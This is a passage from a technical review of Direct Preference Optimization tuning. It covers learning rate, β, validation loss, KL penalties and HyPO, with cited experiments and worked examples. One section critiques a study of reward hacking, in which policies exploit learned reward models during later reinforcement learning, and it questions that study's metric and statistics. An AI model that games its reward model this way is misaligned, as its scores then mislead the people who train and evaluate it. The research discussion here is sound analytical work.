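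Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weights and train pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. This restricts the policies that training can reach. It also changes how far a step at a given learning rate moves the policy, so a rate that works for full fine-tuning may not suit LoRA.

### What sweeps of the learning rate found

Mahadik and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 258,622 preference pairs for one epoch (one pass over the data). They tried at least three learning rates and three values of β on each model. They tested the trained models on four chat benchmarks, where a language model judges the answers, and on seven benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, science and following precise instructions.

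The choice of DPO settings mattered more than the decision to use DPO. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best version would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The best version scored 176 points above the SFT model it started from, and the worst scored roughly 120 points below it. These differences reflect β as well as the learning rate.

The best learning rates were as follows, in units of 10⁻⁶:

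| Qwen3 model | Chat benchmarks | Other benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 (highest tested) | 4 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8 (highest tested) | 8 (highest tested) |
| 4B | 0.4 (lowest tested) | 2 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.4 (lowest tested) | 4 (highest tested) | 1 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4 (highest tested) | 0.4 |

In chat, larger models mostly did best with lower learning rates. On the other benchmarks, the three largest models did better with higher rates, so a low rate did not simply preserve other skills by giving up chat quality. Each setting had only one training run, and several of the best rates lie at the edge of the tested range, so the table shows a tendency rather than exact optima.

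The best rate also depended on the dataset. When the researchers trained the same SFT models on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the highest of the three rates they tried, 4 × 10⁻⁶, gave the best overall score at every model size. They tested nine settings on both datasets, and for the 8B and 14B models, the best of these settings on each dataset was the worst on the other.

The length of the runs may explain part of this reversal. The UltraFeedback runs had about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 on the larger dataset. For the 8B and 14B models, the winning learning rate times the number of steps (ηt) is about 0.0019 on UltraFeedback and 0.0020 on the larger dataset, as expected if ηt is what matters. The match could be a coincidence, since the winning values of β also differed and the products for the 4B model are not close.

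Sweeps over the number of epochs show when more training starts to make a model worse. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using LoRA, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. After every epoch, a Llama-3-70B judge compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of its SFT version. For every starting model, DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. Some runs in earlier experiments peaked within the first epoch, so stopping after a fixed number of epochs is not a safe rule.

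Performance can decline in the same way with related methods. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) proposes a different preference loss, and its Llama-3.2-1B win rates reached 62–67% within two epochs but settled at 51–54% by the fifth.

An early DPO result suggested that longer training was harmless. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. After one epoch the model already ranked its training pairs perfectly, normally a sign of overfitting. Yet the best model, trained for three epochs, scored 7.34 out of 10, compared with 7.00 for a model trained for one epoch, on MT-Bench, a set of 160 chat questions graded by GPT-4.

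Barla and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, because Tunstall and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times lower and updated all the weights. At a low rate, three epochs may still end before the peak. The starting model also mattered, since longer DPO training made the model worse when it followed more than one epoch of SFT.

The task also affects how sensitive training is to the learning rate. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The lowest learning rate they tried, 5 × 10⁻⁶, gave 89.75% accuracy and the highest gave 89.61%, a negligible difference for single runs. The task has only two possible labels, so probability cannot shift to a third answer, which is the failure that P1 represents.

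Preference training on mathematics is probably more sensitive to the learning rate. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports a search over DPO learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ and lists 3 × 10⁻⁷ among its chosen settings. For ORPO, a related method that combines SFT with a preference loss, the standard rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ significantly degraded the models.

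### Why validation loss is a poor guide

In most machine learning, developers decide when to stop training by measuring the loss on held-out data. In DPO, both this validation loss and the training loss can be low even for a policy like P1. Kruzhilov trained pairs of models whose validation losses differed by at most 0.0017 while their KL divergences differed more than threefold.

The loss can also rise while the answers improve. Suppose β = 0.1 and a policy ranks 80% of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 10, and the other 20% wrongly, with a margin of −10. Its validation loss is 0.51. If further training triples every margin, the policy ranks the same pairs correctly, but the loss rises to 0.65 because the wrongly ranked pairs add far more to it. Some of those pairs may have wrong labels or nearly equal answers, so the increase is not good evidence that the model has become worse.

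This may explain why Barla and colleagues found that higher validation losses tended to accompany better win rates. Stopping at the lowest loss would have selected a worse checkpoint.

Mahadik and colleagues tested how well validation loss works for choosing a learning rate and β. They used a regret score that is 0 for the best available setting and 1 for the worst. Averaged over the five model sizes, the setting with the lowest loss had a regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others. For the 0.6B model, the lowest-loss setting was the worst of all on the chat benchmarks. Comparing only runs with the same β did not make validation loss reliable, as the correlation between low loss and overall quality ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

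Ranking accuracy on the training pairs was a good guide for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but a poor one for the three larger models, with correlations of −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

### What to monitor instead

Better signals involve either the chosen answers on their own or fresh answers from the policy. The table compares them for P1 and P2:

| Signal | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
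| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chosen answer's log ratio to the reference model | −0.69 | +0.72 |
| Reverse KL | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Share of good answers if C is bad | 15% | 62% |
| Share of good answers if C is as good as B | 98% | 92% |

Tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers takes no extra computation, because the loss already requires it. A fall is a reason to read some of the model's answers, but Razin and colleagues' experiments showed that the size of the fall is a poor measure of harm. Waiting for the probability to recover is unlikely to help, since nearly every chosen answer that lost probability in the first epoch of Pipano and colleagues' runs kept losing it.

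Developers estimate reverse KL from the policy's own samples. It shows whether the policy is moving towards answers outside the dataset, but not whether the change is good or bad. The same samples also show whether answers are getting longer.

The only direct measure of quality is a judgement of the model's answers, usually reported as a win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts. Developers can probably monitor this during training, although Barla and colleagues write that it is impossible. In their own experiments with an 8B model, generating and judging answers to 805 prompts took about half an hour with the faster of two sampling methods, whereas one epoch of ordinary training took 3.6 hours. Testing several checkpoints per epoch would therefore add a moderate amount of time. The highest of several noisy win rates tends to overstate a model's quality, so the selected checkpoint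 needs a second test on new prompts.

Judge models have their own biases, but two of them ranked the settings in Mahadik and colleagues' sweep very similarly for models of 1.7B parameters and above, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to tell apart.

Short runs can also help to choose the learning rate. After 30% of training, the ranking of settings on all eleven benchmarks had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. For the 4B model, the leading setting at that point also finished best, while the best setting for the 1.7B model gave nearly the worst result. But rankings can fluctuate. In the 1.7B model's UltraFeedback runs, the correlation between the chat ranking and the final chat ranking was only 0.08 after about 20% of training and rose to 0.72 by 30%.

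### The cost of too little training

Keeping a policy very close to the reference model prevents over-optimisation but also limits improvement. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, trained Phi-3 Medium for one or three epochs with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and five values of β. The best DPO model beat the SFT model in 60.7% of comparisons, as scored by a separate reward model, but many runs never improved on it. Lower values of β generally did better, so some of these failures probably came from a high β rather than a low learning rate.

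Monitoring KL together with win rate helps distinguish undertraining from over-optimisation. If KL is small and the win rate against the SFT model is close to 50%, the policy probably needs a higher learning rate or more steps. If KL keeps growing while the win rate falls, training has gone on too long. In Mahadik and colleagues' 14B runs, learning rates of 0.08 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ gave worse chat results than 0.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the learning rate can be too low even for large models.

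The trade-off is particularly clear in chemistry, where researchers can measure both the size of a change and its benefit. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to edit molecules and improve their properties. Higher DPO learning rates generally led to more successful edits and larger improvements, but the edited molecules were less similar to the originals.

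## Raising beta

Unlike a lower learning rate, a higher β changes the loss itself. Most accounts of DPO say that a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. This is true at the minimum of the loss, and usually true in training with the Adam optimiser. It can be false with plain gradient descent, because β also scales every update.

### The best margin at each β

Suppose many annotators compare the same two answers, and a fraction p of them prefer the chosen one. The average loss for this pair is

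−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ)

which is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p, or

Δ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

If 80% of the annotators agree on a pair, the best margin is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.39 at β = 1. Doubling β halves the best margin of every such pair, so a higher β should hold the policy closer to the reference model.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same result as a ratio. At the optimum, the policy's odds of giving the chosen answer rather than the rejected one are the reference model's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). With 80% agreement (p = 0.8), this factor is about a million at β = 0.1 and only 4 at β = 1. When annotators split evenly, the factor is 1 at every β, so the policy should keep the reference model's odds.

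Near-ties therefore restrain a policy much as a higher β does. Chen and colleagues measured this by sampling 32 translations of each sentence from a multilingual model, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, and scoring them with an automatic metric. They first trained the model on pairs of the best and worst translations, then repeated the training with an equal number of near-ties added. The near-ties kept the policy closer to the reference model but made its translations worse at nearly every KL value. A similar experiment on summaries, with about 15% near-ties, had the same result, but weaker. How far a policy moves therefore depends on the pairs as well as on β, and staying close to the reference model does not by itself improve the answers.

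β also expresses an assumption about how noisy the annotators are. If they are noisier than the basic Bradley-Terry model assumes, a one-point difference in reward wins fewer than 73% of comparisons. Kruzhilov shows that the β in the DPO loss is then λ/s, where λ is the price of KL in the RLHF objective and s measures the annotators' noise. Doubling β could mean doubling the price of KL or assuming that the annotators are half as noisy, and the preference data cannot distinguish the two.

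Noisy labels can require a higher β in practice, although the formula, taken literally, gives a lower β for noisier labels. The formula works when a pair has enough labels for their noise to average out. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a low β lets the policy fit each wrong label with a large margin.

### How β scales the updates

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, −βσ(−βΔ), contains β twice. The β inside σ sets how quickly the derivative shrinks as the margin grows. It falls to a tenth of its starting size at a margin of 29 when β = 0.1, and 2.9 when β = 1. The β outside σ scales the whole derivative, so its starting size is β/2. Kruzhilov confirmed this scaling in training runs, where the size of the first gradients was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

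With plain gradient descent, lowering β therefore has two opposite effects. It raises the margin at which training would stop, but it also slows the approach to that margin. To see which effect wins, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively ends once the push falls to some small tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for everything that halts progress in practice, including noise in the updates, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βΔ) = τ and solving for the margin gives

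Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the starting push of β/2 is already below the tolerance τ, so the policy should not move. Above 2τ, the final margin rises with β until β reaches about 4.6τ and then declines, so raising β brings the policy closer to the reference model only beyond that point.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The position of the peak implied a τ of about 0.0006. The table compares the margins that the formula gives for this τ with the measured averages on held-out pairs:

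| β | Margin from the formula | Measured mean margin | Reverse KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 398 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

(At β = 0.1, which the sweep skipped, the formula gives 51.)

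The measured margins and the KL rise and fall as the formula predicts. The measured margins are much smaller than the predicted ones because the formula gives the maximum for a single pair, while the measurements are averages that include many pairs with small margins. This match in shape is weaker evidence than it looks because the value of τ comes from the same runs.

A very low β slows training but does not stop it, contrary to the formula's prediction of no movement below β = 2τ. At β = 0.001 the formula gives a margin of zero, yet the policy moved further from the reference model than it did at β = 0.02.

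For a single pair, the gradient-flow formula u + eᵘ − 1 = ηβ²Gt, with u = βΔ, relates the margin Δ to β. While u is small, the margin is about ηβGt/2, so it grows in proportion to β. Once u is large, the margin is roughly log(ηβ²Gt)/β, which shrinks as β rises. For a fixed amount of training, the margin peaks at the β for which u = 2, and raising β helps only beyond that point. This β is inversely proportional to the square root of ηt, so it is lower for a longer run or a higher learning rate.

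### Equal losses at different distances

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far in log-probability. Comparing losses between runs with different β is therefore misleading.

Kruzhilov produced such a coincidence on purpose. Two runs on UltraFeedback had the same product of learning rate and β, so their margins began to grow at the same speed. In the run with the higher β, the push faded at a smaller margin. The other run kept going until its βΔ, and with it its loss, had caught up. After six epochs, the averages over four repetitions were:

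| | β = 0.01, learning rate 10⁻³ | β = 0.02, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| Reverse KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Win rate | 41.5% | 61.4% |
| Length-adjusted win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| Instructions followed (strict test) | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to a set of chat prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. The run that stayed closer to the reference model gave much better answers, though this wasn't visible in its loss. That run had both a higher β and a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from β.

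Other pairs of runs behaved similarly. On HelpSteer3, two runs with nearly equal losses ended with a tenfold difference in KL. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the losses differed more, by up to 0.03, because the run with the lower β had not fully caught up.

To separate the two roles of β, Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant:

(1/β) log((1 + exp(−βΔ))/2)

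The gradient with respect to the margin becomes −σ(−βΔ), whose magnitude starts at one half for every β. Under the same stopping rule, the final margin is (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), which always falls as β rises. The values of this loss also differ between runs that have moved different distances. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02.

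The rescaled loss makes it possible to change β without also changing the speed of training. It has the same minimum as ordinary DPO and does not in itself produce better models. With plain gradient descent, training on it at a learning rate of βη is equivalent to training on the DPO loss at a rate of η. Over eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, Kruzhilov found no statistically significant difference between the two losses. As β approaches zero, the rescaled loss becomes −Δ/2, whose gradient with respect to Δ does not shrink as Δ grows, and runs with this version were less stable than the rest.

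Adam makes most of this correction automatically. Because it divides each gradient by its recent size, a constant factor such as β cancels out. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in Adam's denominator, normally 10⁻⁸, outweighs them. Kruzhilov estimates that this would halve the first updates only if β were around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵. In runs on UltraFeedback with AdamW, policies trained with β at or below 10⁻⁶ barely moved, while one trained with β = 10⁻³ learned normally. Developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.5. In that range, raising β under Adam keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

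### Why studies disagree about the best β

Some studies find that raising β improves a model, and others find that it makes the model worse. This may be partly because β affects the model's distance from the reference model differently under different optimisers. But most published experiments use Adam with β at or above 0.01, so the peak in Kruzhilov's runs can explain few of the disagreements.

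A more general explanation is that quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away from the reference model. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, which helps if a high learning rate or a long run would otherwise carry it past the best point, but hurts if training already moves it too little. This fits two results that otherwise seem to conflict. In the 2024 scaling study, low-β runs peaked early and then declined, while Ahrabian and colleagues, many of whose runs never beat the SFT model, generally got better results with lower values.

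In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) tested seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002, covering both sides of the best value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs for one epoch, using an 8-bit version of AdamW and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and averaged its scores on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Standard DPO did best at about β = 0.02. Below that it deteriorated quickly, and at β = 0.002 the model lost almost all of its ability. The learning rate was rather aggressive, at five times the one they used for DPO in their main comparison, so 0.02 may not be the best value in other settings.

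The same experiments suggest that the collapse at low β comes largely from how DPO treats rejected answers. A rejected answer usually contains many correct tokens, and DPO lowers the probability of all of them. Dutulescu and colleagues give a rejected token less weight the more closely its gradient aligns with the gradients of chosen answers, because penalising such a token would also harm the chosen answers. All weights fall between 0.27 and 0.73.

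With these weights, performance kept improving as β fell. The average score was 42.0 at β = 0.1 and 47.8 at β = 0.002, compared with 39.9 for the SFT model. The 47.8 was higher than standard DPO's score at any β in the sweep. As a control, Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of their learned weights. With this much simpler change, the model still scored 45.7 at β = 0.002, while random weights gave 44.5.

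The three-answer example shows why a uniform weight helps. P1 and P2 have the same ordinary margin of 2.3. Multiplying the rejected answer's log ratio by 0.489 changes the margin to 0.77 for P1 and 1.50 for P2, so the loss is now lower for P2. More generally, a policy can no longer lower the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities by equal amounts without increasing the loss. Raising β would also have prevented the collapse, but without the gains that the reweighted models made far from the reference model.

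Very noisy pairs can need a much higher β. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on chains of additions and subtractions that it already solved correctly in all of eight attempts. The model compared its own correct solutions, and the solutions with the most and fewest wins became the chosen and rejected answers. Its judgements agreed only weakly with those of a much larger model, with an average rank correlation of 0.15. The researchers used LoRA, AdamW, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and four epochs, then tested each model on 200 harder problems:

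| | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.1% | 26.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.5% | 31.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 38.0% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.8% | 52.0% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.6% | 53.0% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 14.6% | 51.0% |

At the usual β of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. Accuracy rose with every increase in β, but even at 5, the highest value tested, it was lower than SFT's on a single attempt. Hiss and colleagues suggest that SFT is less affected by noisy rankings because it doesn't train against any answers. In this experiment every rejected answer was a correct solution, so training strongly against it was harmful even if the ranking was right.

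Noise may not be the only cause. The researchers also ranked solutions by the model's confidence in its tokens, which agreed better with the larger model's judgements (a correlation of 0.44), but the best DPO model still got only 13.9% right on a single attempt. A high β limited the damage from these pairs but did not make them good training data.

Values of β are also hard to compare between loss functions. SimPO, a related method, averages an answer's log-probability over its tokens, whereas DPO sums it. Dutulescu and colleagues ran SimPO with β = 10. For a 500-token answer, this multiplies the summed log-probability by 10/500 = 0.02, which is less than DPO's default β of 0.1.

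### What a higher β leaves free

Raising β cannot steer a policy from P1 to P2, because both have the same loss at every β. Like lowering the learning rate, it can only make the policy stop earlier on its way to P1.

The 37% limit that Pipano and colleagues derived for a KL penalty confined to the dataset doesn't depend on β either. Raising β moves the probabilities of the compared answers up towards 37% of their reference values, but never above that.

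Raising β also has no effect on the optimal margin when all the labels for a pair agree, because that margin is infinite at every β, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed out in 2023. The optimal DPO policy then never gives the rejected answer, however likely that answer was under the reference model. Most pairs have just one label, so this is the normal case in training, and the margins stay finite only because the gradient shrinks as they grow and training eventually stops.

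Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy. Its loss for a pair is

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

which is lowest at a fixed margin of 1/(2β). If a fraction p of annotators prefer the chosen answer, the best margin is (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, the two methods have these optima:

| Annotators who prefer the chosen answer | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
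| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

In IPO, raising β lowers the target margin for every pair, including those with unanimous labels, and training reduces any margin that exceeds the target. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is a simpler fix that assumes a small fraction ε of the labels are wrong. The loss for a pair with a single label is then lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is about 22 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

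The original form of IPO also reverses the link between β and update size. As Kruzhilov notes, its gradient with respect to the margin starts at −1/β, so lowering β makes the first updates larger. The version in the 2024 scaling study, (βΔ − 1)², has its target at 1/β, and its gradient starts at −2β. A learning rate that suits one version may therefore not suit the other, even at the same β.

IPO still depends only on the margin, so it cannot distinguish P1 from P2 either. Its finite target also does not guarantee better results. On eleven benchmarks, Dutulescu and colleagues measured an average of 40.7 for IPO and 41.0 for DPO, both at a setting of 0.1 that they did not tune for IPO.

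Staying close to the reference model also preserves its mistakes. In some pairs, the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. These are often called pessimistic pairs. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, and 80% of annotators prefer the chosen answer. At β = 0.1, the best policy strongly favours the chosen answer. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by only 4, so it still gives the rejected answer two and a half times as often as the chosen one.

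With long answers, the difference can be much larger. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 40 higher than for the chosen one, the policy needs a margin of 40 just to give them equal probability. At β = 0.1, the push has dropped to 3.6% of its starting strength by then. At β = 0.5, it is about four billionths of its starting strength, so the policy will almost certainly stop learning from the pair while the rejected answer is still more probable. IPO cannot correct such a pair at β = 0.1 either, because its target is a margin of 5. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers beforehand makes these errors fewer and smaller.

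### Adjusting β for each pair

If clean pairs can tolerate a low β and noisy ones need a high β, no single value suits a mixed dataset, so several methods vary it. Wu and colleagues' β-DPO (2024) changes β during training according to the quality and difficulty of the data. Furuta and colleagues multiply β by 2p − 1, where p is the degree of agreement between annotators. A pair with 60% agreement gets a fifth of the usual β, and an evenly split pair has no effect on training.

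Setting β separately for each pair also changes how strongly each pair affects the update. If a developer sets β = 0.1 for a clean pair and β = 0.5 for a noisy one, to hold the policy back on the noisy pair, the noisy pair's push on its margin is five times as strong at the start of training. Adam does not correct this, because it rescales each weight's gradient after the contributions of all the pairs are summed. Dividing each pair's loss by its own β, as in Kruzhilov's rescaled version, would make the starting pushes equal.

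Another option is to label near-ties as ties. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models of comparison that assign ties a probability. The loss still pushes the margin up for pairs with a clear winner, as in DPO, but pulls it back to zero for ties. In experiments on translation and summarisation, adding ties kept the policy closer to the reference model without the loss of quality that the same pairs caused in ordinary DPO. Labelling ties restrains the policy only on pairs where there is little to learn, whereas raising β for the whole dataset also restrains it on pairs with a clear winner.

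### A high β before reinforcement learning

Some developers follow DPO with reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a higher β in DPO leads to more reward hacking during this later stage. A higher β might seem safer because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so its answers should resemble the text on which the reward model is reliable.

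They trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with β set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems to score highly under a group of three small reward models, and tracked its true accuracy. Their measure of hacking damage, which adds up the periods when the reward score had grown more than the accuracy, rose with β from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

Three runs are too few to establish a trend. If β had no effect, the results would still come out in this order one time in six, so the ordering alone cannot justify the reported p < 0.05. The researchers also derived a recommended upper limit for β from a curve fitted to the results, but the curve has three adjustable parameters and could match almost any three rising values.

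The measure is unstable. It divides the reward score and the accuracy by their values at the first step, so a starting value near zero produces enormous numbers. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between the two ratios fell to about minus three million. The formula would give this result if the model got every problem in the first batch wrong and later reached 36% accuracy, because it would then divide the accuracy by a constant of about 10⁻⁷. The damage score ignores negative gaps, so much of that run would have counted as no hacking, however the reward scores changed.

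The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes a policy's answers less varied and that the reward models are then easier to exploit. They measured variety by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. But after DPO, the three versions had almost identical entropies, from 0.81 to 0.82. They also state a proposition that entropy cannot rise as β rises, but their proof sketch leads to the conclusion that it cannot fall. The sketch gives the correct direction for a fixed reward, because a higher β makes exp(r/β) more even across answers.

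The design also cannot isolate the effect of DPO, because Sahoo and colleagues used the same β for the penalty on moving away from the DPO model during reinforcement learning. The most conservative run therefore had a β nearly eight times as high in both stages. All three values were also well above DPO's usual 0.1. A fair test would give every DPO model the same penalty in the second stage, include ordinary values of β and repeat each run several times. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is not a good reason to choose a lower β.

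## Explicit KL penalties and stronger ones

P1 and P2 have the same DPO loss at every β, but P1's reverse KL is 0.68 and P2's is 0.32. Adding a reverse KL penalty to the loss therefore makes P2 the better of the two. With β = 0.1 and a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the total is 0.65 for P1 and 0.62 for P2. P3 gives the chosen answer only 1% of the time but has a lower DPO loss than P2. Its reverse KL is 1.15, so its total is higher than P2's once λ exceeds about 0.31.

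### Why β does not limit the KL

In RLHF, β weights a KL divergence over every possible answer, but in DPO it applies only to the two answers in each pair. *The Importance of Online Data* shows how a DPO policy can therefore shift probability to other answers, using a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of y₁ and y₂ by the same small amount δ. The policy then gives each of them e^(−δ/β) times its ideal probability, and the remaining probability goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 sends 9.5% of the policy's answers to y₃, and an error of 0.1 sends 63%. The reverse KL is infinite in both cases because the reference model never gives y₃.

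A higher β shrinks the share that goes to y₃ for a given δ. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it doesn't keep δ small. Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the KL is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference model gave y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, producing it 9.5% of the time would add about 22 to the reverse KL.

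RLHF avoids this problem if its reward model's scores stay between fixed limits −R and R. The best policy must do at least as well on the KL-penalised objective as the reference model, whose KL is zero. The best policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so its KL can be at most 2R/β, or 20 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), can grow very large on answers outside the data.

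The paper expresses this difference in terms of coverage, which it measures by the largest ratio π/π₀ over all answers. To guarantee a good policy, DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every policy that training could produce, while RLHF needs a bound only for policies within its KL limit. Language models can't practically meet DPO's condition, since a policy that always gave an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would have a ratio of 10¹⁰⁰. These worst-case results explain why DPO can fail but don't predict how often it will.

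### Three ways to measure the divergence

The most direct estimate of reverse KL averages log(π/π₀) over answers sampled from the current policy. Differentiating this average directly gives the average of ∇log π over those answers, which has an expected value of zero, so the penalty would only add noise. The correct gradient is the average of log(π/π₀) × ∇log π. Programmers obtain it by multiplying log π by the log ratio and treating the log ratio as a constant when differentiating. The penalty then pushes hardest against sampled answers whose probability has risen most. In P1, this is answer C, which makes up 83% of the samples.

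This method requires the policy to generate new answers throughout training, one token at a time, which is much slower than scoring existing text. It also misses rare behaviour, because an answer that the policy gives once in a thousand attempts will be absent from most batches, however bad it is.

Forward KL needs samples only from the reference model, so developers can generate them once and reuse them. The estimate averages log(π₀/π) over these samples, and since π₀ is fixed, minimising it amounts to SFT on the reference model's own answers. Forward KL also separates the two policies, at 1.10 for P1 and 0.42 for P2. However, it depends on which answers have lost probability and hardly at all on where that probability went. Suppose a policy halves the probability of everything the reference model normally says and gives the other half to an answer with a reference probability of one in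 a million. The forward KL is 0.69 and the reverse KL is 6.2. If the new answer were a trillion times rarer under the reference model, the forward KL would be practically the same, but the reverse KL would rise to about 20.

A third option is to calculate the KL between the two models' distributions exactly, without sampling, at each position in an answer from the dataset. This is possible because both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The policy's distributions are already available from the DPO step, but the reference model has to stay in memory because storing its probabilities for 50,000 tokens at every position would take far too much space.

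Summing these token-level divergences over answers sampled from the policy would give an unbiased estimate of the full reverse KL, but summing them over dataset answers covers only the contexts in the dataset. Suppose the reference model starts 98% of its answers with "I" and 2% with "Sure", and every answer in the dataset starts with "I". If training turns everything after "Sure" into gibberish and changes nothing else, the penalty on dataset answers is zero. The penalty would rise if the policy started to say "Sure" more often, but it would not depend on what came next.

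All three measures compare the probabilities of texts, not their meanings. P1's reverse KL is 0.68 whether C is a paraphrase of the chosen answer or dangerous advice. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that "Hi there" is closer to "Hit there" than to "Good morning to you" when compared token by token. They instead penalise differences between the internal representations of the policy and the reference model. They train small networks to tell the two models' final-layer vectors apart, and train the policy to make them indistinguishable. They report consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2. However, the vectors come from answers in the dataset, so this penalty also misses changes on other answers.

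### HyPO: adding reverse KL on fresh samples

*The Importance of Online Data* proposes a method called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds the sampled reverse KL to DPO. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Have the current policy answer prompts from the dataset, and compute the log ratio of each new answer to the reference model.
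3. Update the weights using the DPO loss plus λ times the KL estimate.

The new answers don't need labels, so HyPO doesn't train a reward model. Ideally, developers would minimise the DPO loss among policies whose KL is below RLHF's limit of 2R/β. They don't know R for DPO, so they replace the limit with a KL penalty and tune its weight, λ.

The researchers tested HyPO on the Reddit summarisation task with two Pythia models, training for one epoch with LoRA and repeating each run three times. GPT-4 judged the win rates:

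| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO gave better summaries while staying closer to the reference model. For the smaller model, the 4.3-point gain is less than twice the standard deviation between runs (about 2.5 points), so the result for the larger model is more convincing. PPO still had higher win rates than HyPO on the same task.

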